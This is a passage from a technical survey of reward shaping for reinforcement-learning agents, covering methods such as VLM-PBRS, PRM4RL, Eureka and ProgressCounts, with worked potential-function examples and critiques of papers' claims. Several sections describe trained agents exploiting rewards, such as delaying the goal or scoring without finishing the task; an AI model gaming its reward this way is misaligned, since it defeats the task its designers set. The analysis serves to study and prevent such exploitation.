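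When an episode ends at the goal and the scores are used directly as reward, the reward stops there, so an agent with positive scores has a reason to put off finishing. If the reward is instead the difference between successive scores, the agent keeps the value of the last score, as if it stayed in that state forever.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that agents exploit both kinds of reward, and they subtract a constant penalty at every step in all tasks except one, which has its own penalty. When they tried several penalty sizes on Lock with correct rankings, many prevented the direct-reward agents from learning, while the agents trained on differences were much less sensitive to the size. Keeping the base reward and γ would deal with the exploitation itself, as VLM-PBRS does.

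### VLM-PBRS

VLM-PBRS is Müller and Kudenko's 2026 method. It takes the comparisons and the score network from RL-VLM-F and uses the score as a potential, added to a sparse base reward. Training runs as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without help, and the program stores an image of each state.
2. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of stored images, and a vision-language model picks the image in each pair that is closer to the goal.
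3. The score network trains on all the answers collected so far.
4. The program recomputes the shaping reward of every step in the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the agent learns.
5. The agent continues to act and learn with the updated shaping rewards, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

This comes to about 5,000 comparisons over a million steps. Without step 4, old steps would keep shaping rewards computed by an outdated network. Müller and Kudenko base the guarantee on a 2012 result that covers potentials that change during training.

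The potential is

Φ(s) = λ × 1/(1 + e^−σ(s)), with λ = 0.9,

and Φ is 0 in terminal states. The squashing function supplies the limits that comparisons lack, because it keeps every potential between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1. A score of 0 gives Φ = 0.45, and a score of 2 gives 0.79.

In these experiments, the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the object is in its goal position, until the episode ends after 500 or 280 steps. With γ = 0.99, holding the object in place for 100 steps gives a discounted return of about 63, while the shaping rewards of a whole episode add up to less than 1 in absolute value. The potential therefore matters mainly before the agent has found the goal. As with PixL2R, a nonzero potential at the time limit would have little effect, adding at most 0.054 to the return even in the shorter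 episodes.

Müller and Kudenko trained agents on four tasks from Meta-World (opening a door, a window and a drawer, and pressing a button) and three in a simulated kitchen (opening a microwave, flipping a light switch and turning a burner knob). They ran each method five times per task and compared VLM-PBRS with the sparse reward alone, a hand-written dense reward, and RL-VLM-F's score added to the sparse reward. They measured the discounted return on the sparse reward, so an agent that collected shaping reward without doing the task would score low.

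VLM-PBRS beat the sparse reward on all seven tasks, though only slightly on the door and the drawer. On the button and the window, every run was close to the best policy within 200,000 steps, and on the button VLM-PBRS learned faster than the dense reward. Learning was slower and less reliable on the kitchen tasks. RL-VLM-F did about as well as VLM-PBRS on the window and the microwave, but it interfered with learning on the button, the burner and the light switch. RL-VLM-F had a lower return than the sparse reward on the tasks where the vision-language model's answers were worst.

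The version of RL-VLM-F in this comparison is weaker than the original. It used a single prompt and the same small open models as VLM-PBRS, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, while Wang and colleagues used two prompts and the much larger Gemini Pro and GPT-4V. The result is good evidence that poor answers do less harm in a potential than in a reward, but little evidence of how well RL-VLM-F performs at its best. The agents trained with the sparse and dense rewards also had replay buffers five times as large as the other agents', which may have affected how quickly they learned.

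In further tests, five comparisons per batch gave the worst results on all four Meta-World tasks, while 10, 20 and 40 were about equally good. Switching to a loss that should cope better with noisy answers made no difference.

### How good the answers were

To measure the model's accuracy, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from expert runs and had it compare all 10,000 ordered pairs. The correct answer was the image with the object nearer its goal position or, if those distances were equal, the one with the gripper nearer the object. Always picking the second image would be right 49.5% of the time.

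| Task | Accuracy | Picked second image |
|---|---|---|
| Button | 0.594 | 81% |
| Window | 0.547 | 94% |
| Drawer | 0.477 | 93% |
| Door | 0.485 | 89% |
| Microwave | 0.753 | 40% |
| Burner | 0.702 | 41% |
| Light switch | 0.604 | 56% |

The Meta-World answers came from Ovis2 and the kitchen answers from Qwen3-VL. Ovis2 had a strong bias towards the second image. Each pair appears once in each order, so a model that always picks the second image picks each image once. The network can learn a preference from a pair only if the model picks the same image both times.

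On the window task, Ovis2 chose the first image 639 times, so it can have picked the same image both times for at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs. It gave about 520 more correct answers than a model that always picks the second image would, so its consistent choices must have been right about nine times in ten. On the drawer and door tasks, it gave fewer correct answers than such a model would, so its consistent choices were wrong more often than right.

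VLM-PBRS still did slightly better than the sparse reward on the drawer and the door. Müller and Kudenko suggest two possible explanations, that a few of the answers were good or that the method encouraged exploration in general. The deficit makes the first less likely.

Another experiment points to exploration. Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave correct answers but flipped each with a fixed probability, and trained 20 agents on the door task at each level of accuracy. Agents learned faster with more accurate answers, and the benefit was clear from 60% accuracy upwards. Below 50%, the potential steered agents away from the goal, and at first they tended to do worse than agents trained on the sparse reward alone. They recovered even when every answer was wrong, as the guarantee predicts, but more surprisingly, they went on to outperform the sparse-reward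 agents.

Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping rewards led to more exploration, even if it was in the wrong direction. The size of the potential could cause this. If Φ were 0.45 everywhere, every step would earn a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.0045. An agent whose value estimates start near zero would slightly lower its estimate for each action it tried, and so would favor actions it had not tried. A control with a random potential would show how much of the gain doesn't depend on the language model's answers.

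### Errors that repetition can and cannot fix

A model that is right 60% of the time could be making either of two kinds of error. In the first, it has a 60% chance of being right on every pair of states, independently each time it is asked. The majority of nine answers about a pair is then right 73% of the time, and the majority of 99 about 98% of the time. Because the answers favour the better state on average, the scores end up in the right order with enough questions.

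The model might instead always be right on 60% of the pairs and always wrong on the rest. Repeating a query would then give the same answer each time, so the share c would be 1 for every pair, right or wrong. Training would push apart the scores of a wrongly ranked pair as strongly as those of a correctly ranked one.

The errors in Lin and colleagues' artificial answers were all independent, because each copy received its own random flips. The jump from no return to a nearly optimal one at 60% accuracy is therefore a best case. Mixtral's improvement with five questions suggests that many of its mistakes on those tasks varied from one answer to the next. The preference for speed on Hopper looks like an error that repeating the question would not remove, but the five-question test did not include Hopper.

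A bias towards the second image is also systematic if the images keep their order, but it is easy to correct by asking about each pair in both orders. A purely positional preference then splits the answers evenly, which moves the two images' scores closer together. VLM-PBRS gets much of this benefit because it draws the images of each pair in random order. Questions are wasted when their answers cancel out, as most of Ovis2's did on the window task.

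Some disagreements about rankings come from ambiguity rather than error. In one image the gripper may hold the handle firmly, while in another it has lost its grip but the door is further open. Müller and Kudenko point out that either could count as closer to the goal. The prompt therefore has to specify which criterion takes priority. In their kitchen prompt, they told the model to look at the object first and the gripper second.

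### Rankings for teams of agents

When several agents share a reward, each must work out how much it contributed. If two agents each receive a reward of 1 whenever either presses one of two switches, one may learn to press both while the other stands idle. Ranking the team's overall state does not solve this, because one agent's good move can cancel out another's bad one.

In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) have a language model rank each pair of states once per agent. The description labels one agent "ego" and the others "teammates", and the model judges whether the ego agent's action helped the team. In one task, the prompt adds that the teammate will take the best action available. Otherwise the ranking might reward an agent for constantly changing its plans to suit an undecided teammate. Each role has its own score network, shared by all agents in that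 role.

Each agent's reward is the change in its own score, except that an agent that stays still receives 0. This keeps idle agents from being rewarded for their teammates' work, but the rewards no longer telescope. If a teammate's move lowers an agent's score from 0.7 to 0.3 while that agent stands still, the agent loses nothing. If it then acts and brings the score back to 0.7, it earns 0.4, and it could earn that again each time the teammate undid its work in the same way. Like the 2024 method, the formula omits γ.

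Lin and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with three training runs for each ranking source:

- Two agents have to press a switch each to open a door. With rankings from GPT-4o, they reached the best possible return within 250,000 steps. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters led to slower learning, and the 8-billion version failed to train a useful policy.
- One agent clears rubble while the other heals victims, some of whom the rubble blocks off. All the language models led to the best return. Rankings from a hand-written rule did so a little more slowly, because the rule insisted on clearing the blocking rubble first even when the agent was standing next to another piece.
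- Five pistons push a ball to the left by moving up and down. Both versions of Llama trained the best policy within 18,000 steps, while GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics and slowed learning slightly.

Two queries per pair to the larger Llama model were enough for the switch agents to reach the best return. On all three tasks, agents trained with the method learned faster than agents trained on the team reward alone or with two standard methods that split a team's value among its members. However, Lin and colleagues note that those two methods learn much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, and the plots end by then.

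Ranking states also requires a description of the goal. Lin and colleagues obtain one by letting the agents act without a time limit until they happen to complete the task, then describing the states in which the team received a reward. This works in small environments, but the chance of completing the task by luck falls exponentially as the task gets longer.

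## Potentials from plans and background knowledge written by a model

In VLM-PBRS, a vision-language model answers about 5,000 questions for each task. Getting a plan from a model takes far fewer questions, because one list of steps describes a path of states between the start and the goal.

The plan can be useful even if it would fail when followed exactly. Suppose the plan is for a robot to fetch a key, open a door and drive to the goal, but the robot's wheels slip on one step in ten. A robot that followed the plan blindly would soon be in the wrong place. Holding the key and standing at the open door would still be progress toward the goal, so a potential function can give those states high values and leave the agent to learn how to get from one to the next.

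### Planning in a simpler version of the task

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Model-based Search*, Bhambri, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a language model plan in a simplified version of each task and trained the agent on the original. They began with small BabyAI grids and gpt-3.5-turbo. Actions have partly random effects in the original task, while the simplified version is deterministic and every action has its intended effect.

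In the DoorKey task, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal square. The prompt describes the grid as three rows of words. In one example, the top row is "unseen door unseen", the middle row is "key wall unseen" and the bottom row is "agent wall goal", and the agent faces left. The model first chose to pick up the key, which is impossible because the key is above the agent, not in front of it. A verifier, a program that has the layout and the rules, rejected the action and added a list of the possible actions to the prompt. The model then correctly chose to turn right, which is the first of the 11 actions in the shortest plan.

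The model could take up to 30 steps, with up to 10 corrections at each. For comparison, Bhambri and colleagues also had the model write the whole plan at once without a verifier, trained an ordinary agent for 100,000 steps, and computed the shortest plan with a search algorithm.

| Task | Success without verifier | Success with verifier | Plan length with verifier | Path length of trained agent | Shortest plan |
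|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0% | 100% | 15.2 | 18.4 | 11 |
| Empty-Random | 0% | 100% | 27.0 | 5.5 | 4 |
| LavaGap | 0% | 100% | 16.0 | 9.5 | 6 |

Bhambri and colleagues write that the verified plans came closest to the optimum in length and reward, but this is true only in DoorKey. The reward they list there, 0.945, must be a mistake because it is higher than the 0.90 of the shortest plan. By their scoring formula, a plan of 15.2 steps should get about 0.86, which is still closer to 0.90 than the trained agent's 0.83.

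In Empty-Random, an empty room of nine cells, the model took 27 steps to reach a goal that can be reached in 4, which looks more like wandering than planning. The verifier rules out every impossible action, so even a program that chose at random among the rest would sometimes reach the goal, but the comparison doesn't include such a program. The verifier also needs the whole layout, and anyone who has the layout of a small grid can compute the plan directly. Bhambri and colleagues present the grids as a proof of concept for problems where search takes too much computation.

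### Plans made of subgoals

The other three environments, Household, Mario and Minecraft, are larger grids with longer tasks. Here the simplification is hierarchical, so the model plans over subgoals instead of single moves. The prompt lists the possible subgoals, with their conditions and effects, in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems.

In Minecraft, the agent has to build a ladder. It collects wood, processes it, makes a plank at one workshop and a stick at another, and joins them at a third. Under the rules in the prompt, the shortest plan has seven actions, because the plank and the stick each need their own piece of wood. In Mario, the agent starts upstairs, slides down a tube it can't climb back up, and has to find two keys before it climbs a ladder. The ladder breaks after one climb, so an agent that goes up with only one key can never finish. In the example prompt for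 Mario, the model's first answer was to pick up a key while still upstairs, and the verifier rejected it.

Such a verifier checks the plan against the written rules, not the game. In the description of the Household environment, the robot picks up a key, charges itself and then opens a door, but the PDDL rules allow charging only after the door is open. If the description gives the true order, a plan can pass the check and still reward the agent for the wrong sequence.

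*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) combines a long-term plan with a progress function that serves as the potential. If each subgoal has its own progress function, the potential switches during the episode, and the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy needs extra conditions.

### How much the plans helped

For the BabyAI tasks, Bhambri and colleagues trained agents with PPO and A2C, two algorithms that adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They compared agents with and without the extra reward, running each setting five times. In one version, the agent also received the task as text. The extra reward helped most on DoorKey, helped less on LavaGap, and made no clear difference on Empty-Random. The Empty-Random result is not surprising, since the task is easy and the plans were 27 steps long. On a slightly larger DoorKey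 grid, they reported sample efficiency gains of about 29% for PPO and 52% for A2C.

They also tried the plan the model wrote without a verifier. Only one of its actions was correct, which earned the agent a bonus of 0.1, and the agent learned no faster. A failed plan can therefore mark useful states, but only where a sequence of its actions is correct.

On Household, Mario and Minecraft, the agents trained for up to 5 million steps with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. Bhambri and colleagues show the results as learning curves and give no number for the speed-up, so the size of any gain is hard to state. The agent also makes random choices slightly less often each time it reaches one of the plan's subgoals. Unless the agents without shaping had the same exploration schedule, this could explain part of any difference between the curves.

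### A bonus or a difference of potentials

Bhambri and colleagues call their method potential-based, but the algorithm they describe uses a plain bonus. They assign uniformly increasing values to the state-action pairs in the plan and add the matching value to the base reward in the agent's stored experience, without subtracting anything when the agent goes back.

An agent could earn more by moving back and forth between two states of the plan than by reaching the goal, as with the plain bonus for steps right in the row of five cells. The agents apparently didn't get stuck in such a loop, since none of the BabyAI learning curves showed harm from shaping, but the theorem does not rule it out.

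The October 2024 version of the paper defines the extra reward as a difference in potentials. For states, it is Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), without γ, although the agents' discount is 0.99. Omitting γ adds (1 − γ)Φ(next state) to the reward at every step. This is at most 0.01 if the potential never exceeds 1, but it can still change the best route. Suppose the plan takes 11 steps, with potentials that rise by 0.09 a step to 0.9, and the goal has a potential of 0 and a reward of 1. A 10-step shortcut runs through states that are not in the plan and have a potential of 0. The shortcut returns 0.914, while the plan returns 0.951, of which 0.904 is base reward and 0.047 comes from shaping, so the agent learns to prefer the longer route. This case is plausible because the verified plans were all longer than necessary.

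### Potentials on state-action pairs

A plan specifies actions as well as states, so it is natural to let the potential depend on both. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced two ways to do this. The look-ahead form uses the next state and the next action:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The sum telescopes as before, but it leaves −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action the agent chooses. The best return after action a becomes Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so actions with higher potential have more subtracted from their return.

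In cell 1 of the row, with γ = 0.9, the best return is 0.81 after a step right and 0.656 after a step left. If the potential is 0.3 for right and 0 for left, the shaped values are 0.51 and 0.656, and an agent that picks the higher value steps left, although the advice was to step right. To correct this, the agent adds the potential back when choosing and takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). This restores the values 0.81 and 0.656, so the agent steps right.

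The look-back form uses the previous pair instead:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous s, previous a)/γ.

Summing the shaping rewards from any step onwards leaves −Φ(previous pair)/γ, which the agent's next choice cannot change, so the actions keep their ranking without a correction. The 2024 paper gives this form for its state-action pairs. The end of the episode again causes a problem. The shaping rewards of an episode of N steps add up to γᴺ⁻¹Φ(last pair), and a plan with increasing values gives its last pair the highest value. Unless the programmer sets the potential of the final pair to zero, the agent has an extra reason to finish with the plan's last move rather than by a shorter route.

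*Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) shows that the look-ahead form also biases the direction in which algorithms such as PPO and A2C change the policy. Waiting until the end of each episode and then adding back everything that shaping contributed removes the bias, but training is then identical to training without the advice. Xiao and colleagues therefore add Φ(s, a) back in a method that updates during the episode, using a learned estimate of future reward. Agents trained this way learned faster in a grid world and in a task where a car has to climb a hill.

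In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to turn any bonus into a potential. Their method learns an extra value function from the bonus and uses it as a changing potential. A later analysis found that the method can still alter the optimal policy, so it doesn't guarantee that a plain bonus made from a plan will leave that policy unchanged.

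### Knowledge collected once and reused

In *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected general knowledge of an environment, such as that it is good to avoid walls and grab food. They used this knowledge for many tasks, whereas a plan is good for only one.

First they trained an agent that seeks out unfamiliar states and recorded what it did. Then they turned stretches of the recording into text and had a language model comment on them without knowing which task would follow. They converted the comments into a potential in three ways:

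- In BK-Code, the model writes a Python function that scores the current observation and the last five steps, and revises it over 20 rounds after seeing its outputs.
- In BK-Pref, the model picks the better of two five-step stretches. A network learns a potential for each state so that the stretch with the higher total tends to win, as in the Bradley–Terry model. When the model will not choose, the training pulls the two totals together.
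- In BK-Goal, the model suggests goals for each stretch, and the program stores them. During training, the program looks up the three most similar stretches and measures how well the agent's recent behaviour matches their goals. If the goals score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.35, the potential is the highest, 0.5.

All three use recent history, so the guarantee holds for a state that includes it.

Zhang and colleagues write that they prove their potentials improve sample efficiency, but their derivation shows only that the optimal policies stay the same. It assumes that the potential's discount matches the task's. Because it sums over an endless episode, it also requires a potential that is bounded and equals zero wherever an episode really ends. Faster learning can't be proved without assuming something about the quality of the model's comments, and the derivation makes no such assumption. The evidence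 for a speed-up is therefore experimental, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning down.

The experiments used Minigrid, the grid world behind BabyAI, with maps of 20 to 30 cells a side, and Crafter, a survival game. The recorded Minigrid data contained no keys and nothing purple, but agents that had to find keys or purple objects still learned faster than agents with any of four standard exploration bonuses, two of which also used text. The same potentials helped agents visit two objects in order and pick objects up, though BK-Code was less reliable. On Crafter, BK-Pref and BK-Goal did best on most tasks, while BK-Code could not run because the agent sees only images. Since the potential doesn't contain the target, it can't lead the agent to the right object, but it probably helps by steering the agent towards objects in general and away from empty floor.

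BK-Code performed worse with weaker language models. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters could not write working code, but the preferences and goals it produced were only slightly worse than those from the GPT models.

Producing the background knowledge is worthwhile if it is reused across tasks. With GPT-4, it cost $18 for BK-Code, $54 for BK-Goal and $90 for BK-Pref, and the agents called no language model during training. However, the recording took 5 million steps of exploration, while some of the comparisons between methods were made after only 2 million steps. For a single task, this would be too much preparation unless data that is easier to collect is good enough. Recordings of random behaviour also worked on the simple Minigrid tasks, but on the harder Crafter task they gave the model less to learn from.

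### When a state is hard to put into words

Both methods require someone to describe states in text, which Bhambri and colleagues say is difficult for spatial relations. With their nine-word description of the DoorKey grid, the model has to infer from the word order that the key is above the agent. The description also omits whether the door is open, which a programmer can add because the program that runs the grid stores it.

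A half-folded cloth is much harder to describe in text. Its state is the position of every part of the fabric, including the layers underneath. "The cloth is half folded" fits many states, including some that need only one more pull and others where the robot has to start again. A list of coordinates would distinguish these states, but it would be long and hard for a language model to interpret. A text-only model can't assign different potentials to two states with the same description, however good its background knowledge of folding is.

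Zhang and colleagues used programs from earlier projects to turn Minigrid and Crafter states into text descriptions. BK-Code and BK-Pref need descriptions only for the recorded data. After that, BK-Code's function and BK-Pref's network use the agent's ordinary observations. BK-Goal needs a description at every training step. On one Minigrid task, it took 25.4 hours, compared with about 6.6 for each of the other two methods, mostly because it had to convert text into vectors during training.

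## Progress functions written as program code

A simulator stores the angle of a door and the position of a gripper as numbers, so a program can compute progress from them without a text description of the scene. BK-Code used such a program as a potential function, while other systems use one as the agent's entire reward.

*Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) gives two reasons to prefer code. A person can read and correct it, and the agent doesn't have to query the language model during training. The model writes the program in one answer, or a few if the first attempt fails, and the program can then score millions of states with very little computation.

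The environment has to supply the variables that the code uses, and someone has to tell the model their names. This is less work than describing every state in words, but the approach does not help an agent that sees only camera images.

### Text2Reward and Eureka

In two systems from 2023, a language model wrote a complete dense reward as a program, and the agent trained on it instead of the sparse reward. For *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a sentence about the task and a Python outline of the environment. The outline lists, for example, a cube's position and velocity and a function that checks whether the robot is holding it. They ran each program and returned any error messages to GPT-4, and this cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero.

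After training, a person watched a video of the agent and commented on it, and GPT-4 revised the program. In one task, the robot had to stack one cube on another and let go, but it kept holding the cube, so a person wrote that it should release it. The new program gave a reward of 5 per step while the cube rested in place and 10 once the robot had let go. After a second comment, the success rate rose from zero to almost 100%, although this worked well only when the first prompt had included an expert's program for a similar task. In 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained on the generated programs did about as well as or better than agents trained on expert rewards.

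Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the person with an automatic search:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the simulator's source code, without its reward, and writes 16 reward programs.
2. A separate agent trains on each program. A fitness function, which measures how well a trained agent does the task, scores the results.
3. GPT-4 receives the best program and a summary of its training, including how each part of the reward changed over time.
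4. GPT-4 writes 16 revised programs, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

One search takes 80 training runs, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. They state that Eureka outperformed expert rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or exceeded the expert rewards on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without the details of each reward component, the average score on the first benchmark fell by 28.6%.

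Because these programs are readable code, people can find mistakes in them that nobody could find by looking at the weights of a neural network. One of the printed programs, for example, penalizes the hand for spinning an object faster than 0.5. The formula makes the penalty largest just above 0.5 and almost zero at 1.5, so above 0.5 the hand loses less by spinning the object faster.

Later work mostly tried to reduce the computation the search needs. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* found that Eureka's 16 programs often included the same reward under different variable names, which wastes training runs. *RF-Agent* (2026) uses a tree search instead of keeping only the best program. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) checks that each program runs and returns output of the right shape before training an agent on it. *When LLM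 Reward Design Fails* (2026) diagnoses why a program failed and repairs that fault, instead of trying hundreds of candidates.

By October 2026, Eureka's loop had become a standard comparison method. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a version with two rounds of two programs, in which a GPT model compares the candidates instead of following a fixed selection rule. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids the training runs. Its language model revises code after a single trial, which is much faster but gives lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from long training.

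### Why a reward program is not a difference of potentials

Potential-based shaping rewards a change of state, while most generated programs reward being in a state. One of Text2Reward's programs for opening a cabinet door adds up four terms at every step:

- −0.4 × the distance from the gripper to the handle
- 0.4 × (the door's angle − the target angle)
- −0.2 × the size of the action
- 1 if the handle is not moving

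Suppose the target is 1.5 radians and the gripper rests on the handle of the closed door. If the agent never moves, it receives −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 per step, for a return of 8 with γ = 0.95. If it opens the door in 20 steps, it loses the last term while the door moves and then receives 1 per step. This return is less than 3, so by this calculation the best policy is to leave the door shut.

No potential function on states could produce this reward. If two actions lead from the same state to the same next state, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the same for both, but this program subtracts a larger penalty for the larger action. The expert-written rewards in these benchmarks are not differences of potentials either.

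Xie and colleagues nevertheless report that agents learned the cabinet task faster with generated code than with the expert reward. One possible reason is that the generated code's check for a still handle allows slow movement, so a robot that opens the door slowly keeps the bonus, though the check in the same benchmark's expert program also allows some movement.

Eureka's search offers some protection because it discards programs with low fitness scores, such as one that teaches an agent to stand still. The search selects programs using the task's own reward, but the agent never trains on that reward. Bahrpeyma points out that generating or revising reward code does not by itself preserve the optimal policy or prevent agents from exploiting the reward. He suggests restricting the model to forms that carry a guarantee, such as potential-based shaping.

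### PRM4RL

PRM4RL, the method of *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, imposes this restriction. The language model writes only a measure of progress, and a fixed formula turns it into a reward. A single prompt to GPT-4o produces three things:

- A list of subtasks, each a verb and a noun, such as "grasp object".
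- A detection function Ψ(s), a chain of if-statements that works out the current subtask from the state. In one example, the subtask is "move to object" for as long as the gripper is more than 0.3 from the object.
- A progress function Φ(s), which adds the number of finished subtasks to a fraction between 0 and 1 for the current one.

Two earlier planning methods queried a model during training to update the plan or to check whether a subtask was complete. Ψ makes these queries unnecessary. The agent's observation also includes the name of the current subtask, converted into a vector. The state already determines the subtask, so this adds no memory of the past and the problem is still a Markov decision process.

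The reward for moving from s to s′ is

R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + r_bonus × [s′ meets the success condition],

where the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The last term is a sparse base reward, and the rest is potential-based shaping.

### Opening a door

Take a robot that has to reach a door handle, grip it and pull the door open by 60 degrees. Let

Φ = (finished subtasks + fraction of the current one) / 3.

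Dividing by 3 keeps Φ between 0 and 1. PRM4RL omits this division. While the robot reaches for the handle, the fraction is the share of the initial 30 cm that the robot has covered. During the grip, the fraction stays at 0 until the fingers hold the handle, and during the pull, it is the door's angle divided by 60 degrees. The base reward is 1 when the door is open, which ends the episode, and γ is 0.99. To keep the table short, each row is one time step, although a real robot would take many steps between rows.

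| State after the step | Φ | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper 30 cm from the handle (start) | 0 | – |
| Gripper 12 cm away | 0.6/3 = 0.200 | 0.198 |
| Fingers at the handle | 1/3 = 0.333 | 0.130 |
| Handle gripped | 2/3 = 0.667 | 0.327 |
| Door open 18 degrees | 2.3/3 = 0.767 | 0.092 |
| Gripper slips off | 1/3 = 0.333 | −0.437 |
| Handle gripped again | 2.3/3 = 0.767 | 0.426 |
| Door open 60 degrees (end) | 0 by rule | −0.767 |

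When the gripper slips, the detection function finds that the robot no longer holds the handle and goes back to the second subtask. The agent loses 0.437 on the step where it made the mistake. Under the sparse reward, it would have received 0, as on every step before the end. The agent gains 0.426 when it grips the handle again.

After discounting, the slip and the new grip together subtract 0.015 from the agent's return, so the agent gains nothing by letting go on purpose. The slip also delays the base reward by two steps, which lowers its discounted value from 0.961 to 0.941.

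The order of the checks in Ψ matters. If the program checked the door's angle first, it would classify the robot as still pulling because the angle is 18 degrees. Φ would stay at 0.767, the penalty for the slip would be only 0.008, and the agent would get no reward for grasping the handle again. The best policy would be the same, but the agent would have less help finding it.

### What the theorems cover

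The paper's main theorem is that a policy is optimal for the full PRM4RL reward exactly when it is optimal for the success bonus alone. The proof is the one from 1999. A corollary is that shaping does not stop a learning algorithm from converging, which is useful only if the algorithm would have converged without shaping. Another theorem shows that shaping in Q-learning is equivalent to adding Φ to the initial value estimates. This equivalence also holds for a misleading Φ, so it does not prove that shaping makes learning faster, although the paper presents it as a result about efficiency.

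The formula has no exception for terminal states. As with PixL2R, this does little harm when a 500-step episode runs out of time with γ = 0.99, but it could matter if an episode ended early in the wrong state.

Φ must also be bounded. The prompt asks for fractions between 0 and 1, but nothing enforces this, and the paper's printed example for picking up an object and moving it to a goal breaks the rule. Once the object is off the table, the program computes

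fraction = 1 − (distance to the goal) / (distance from the starting point).

The second distance should be the one from the starting point to the goal. If the robot has lifted the object 2 cm and the goal is still 20 cm away, the fraction is 1 − 20/2 = −9 and Φ is 2 − 9 = −7. Φ was above 1 before the lift, so lifting the object correctly lowers it by more than 8. This drop grows without limit as the object's distance from its starting point approaches zero. Clipping the fraction to the range from 0 to 1 would fix this.

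The same program returns values well above 2 while the object is on its way to the goal, then returns 1 when the object reaches it. The paper gives the program as a sample of GPT-4o's output and does not say whether any agent trained on it.

The discount factor can also make the shaping reward negative when the agent makes progress. The PPO agents used γ = 0.8, so a step earns a positive shaping reward only if Φ grows by more than a quarter of its current value. At Φ = 2, the agent would have to complete more than half a subtask in one step. Ordinary progress is slower than this and earns a negative reward, though a smaller one than the −0.4 for standing still.

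### Results on robot tasks

The experiments covered ten Meta-World tasks and five from ManiSkill, another robot simulator, with five training runs each. They compared PRM4RL with Text2Reward, the benchmarks' expert-written dense rewards, and ELLM, which rewards an agent for completing subtasks suggested by a language model. PRM4RL learned faster and succeeded more often on nearly all the tasks. On two of them, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the other methods' success rates stayed below 15%. The paper reports most of its other results only in curves and charts.

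Tests with parts of the system removed help explain the gain. When the agent received Φ as its reward at each step, the success rate first rose and then fell, while the reward it collected kept rising. The agent had found ways to score well without finishing the task. This is good evidence for rewarding the change in Φ instead, since both versions used the same program and subtask names.

Agents trained on the expert reward did about as well with the subtask names as without them. Without the names, PRM4RL learned more slowly but still beat Text2Reward. The names mattered more when trained agents had to do tasks they had not seen, such as closing a drawer after being trained to turn on a tap.

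The comparison is not entirely fair to Text2Reward. The experiment used Text2Reward's published programs from before any human feedback for seven tasks, and new programs for the rest. It did not include Eureka, so the results don't show whether PRM4RL would beat a long search like Eureka's. Meta-World's own reward code is also public, and GPT-4o may have been trained on it.

### Bonuses for rarely seen levels of progress

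Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, also have a language model write code that measures progress. Their method, ProgressCounts, uses the code only to sort states into levels, then rewards the agent for reaching levels it has rarely seen. They don't trust the code's output enough to use it directly as a reward.

GPT-4-Turbo receives a sentence about the task, the list of variables and three helper functions for distances and rotations. It returns one progress variable per subtask and states whether each should go up or down. For turning a cup with two handles, the variables are the average distance of the hands from the handles and the angle left to turn. A fixed rule then divides the range of each variable into levels, 20 for the first of two subtasks and 1,000 for the last, so that the agent explores most finely near the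 goal. The agent's reward is

base reward + λ / √(number of visits to the level).

Before multiplying by the weight λ, the reward is 1 for the first visit to a level, 0.1 for the hundredth and 0.01 for the ten-thousandth. In the door example, an agent that had often gripped the handle but rarely moved the door would get the largest reward for moving it.

Sarukkai and colleagues tested their progress functions on Bi-DexHands, the benchmark of 20 two-handed tasks that Ma and colleagues had used for Eureka. They trained agents with four progress functions per task and kept the best. The resulting agents succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 56% for Eureka.

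The overall difference was less than four percentage points, but the gap was large on some tasks. ProgressCounts succeeded far more often at removing a bottle cap (94% against 32%) and far less often at lifting a pot (22% against 70%). The saving in training is the stronger result, since ProgressCounts needed 4 runs per task and Eureka needed 80. When Sarukkai and colleagues gave each of the four runs 20 times as many steps, the best agent succeeded in 55% of attempts to throw two objects between the hands at once, while the other methods' agents almost never succeeded.

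They also tried using the progress values directly as the reward, with one training run per task. Average success fell to 45%. Success at opening a door outward fell from 99% to 31%, although success at closing one rose from 90% to 100%. They did not test a difference of potentials, and the PRM4RL experiments did not include count-based bonuses, so it is unclear which use of a progress function works better.

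When GPT-4-Turbo chose the levels for the cup task itself instead of using the fixed rule, it guessed the ranges of the variables wrongly and success dropped from 97% to zero. Removing the helper functions had the same effect on a catching task, because the model then mixed the object's speed into its measure of progress.
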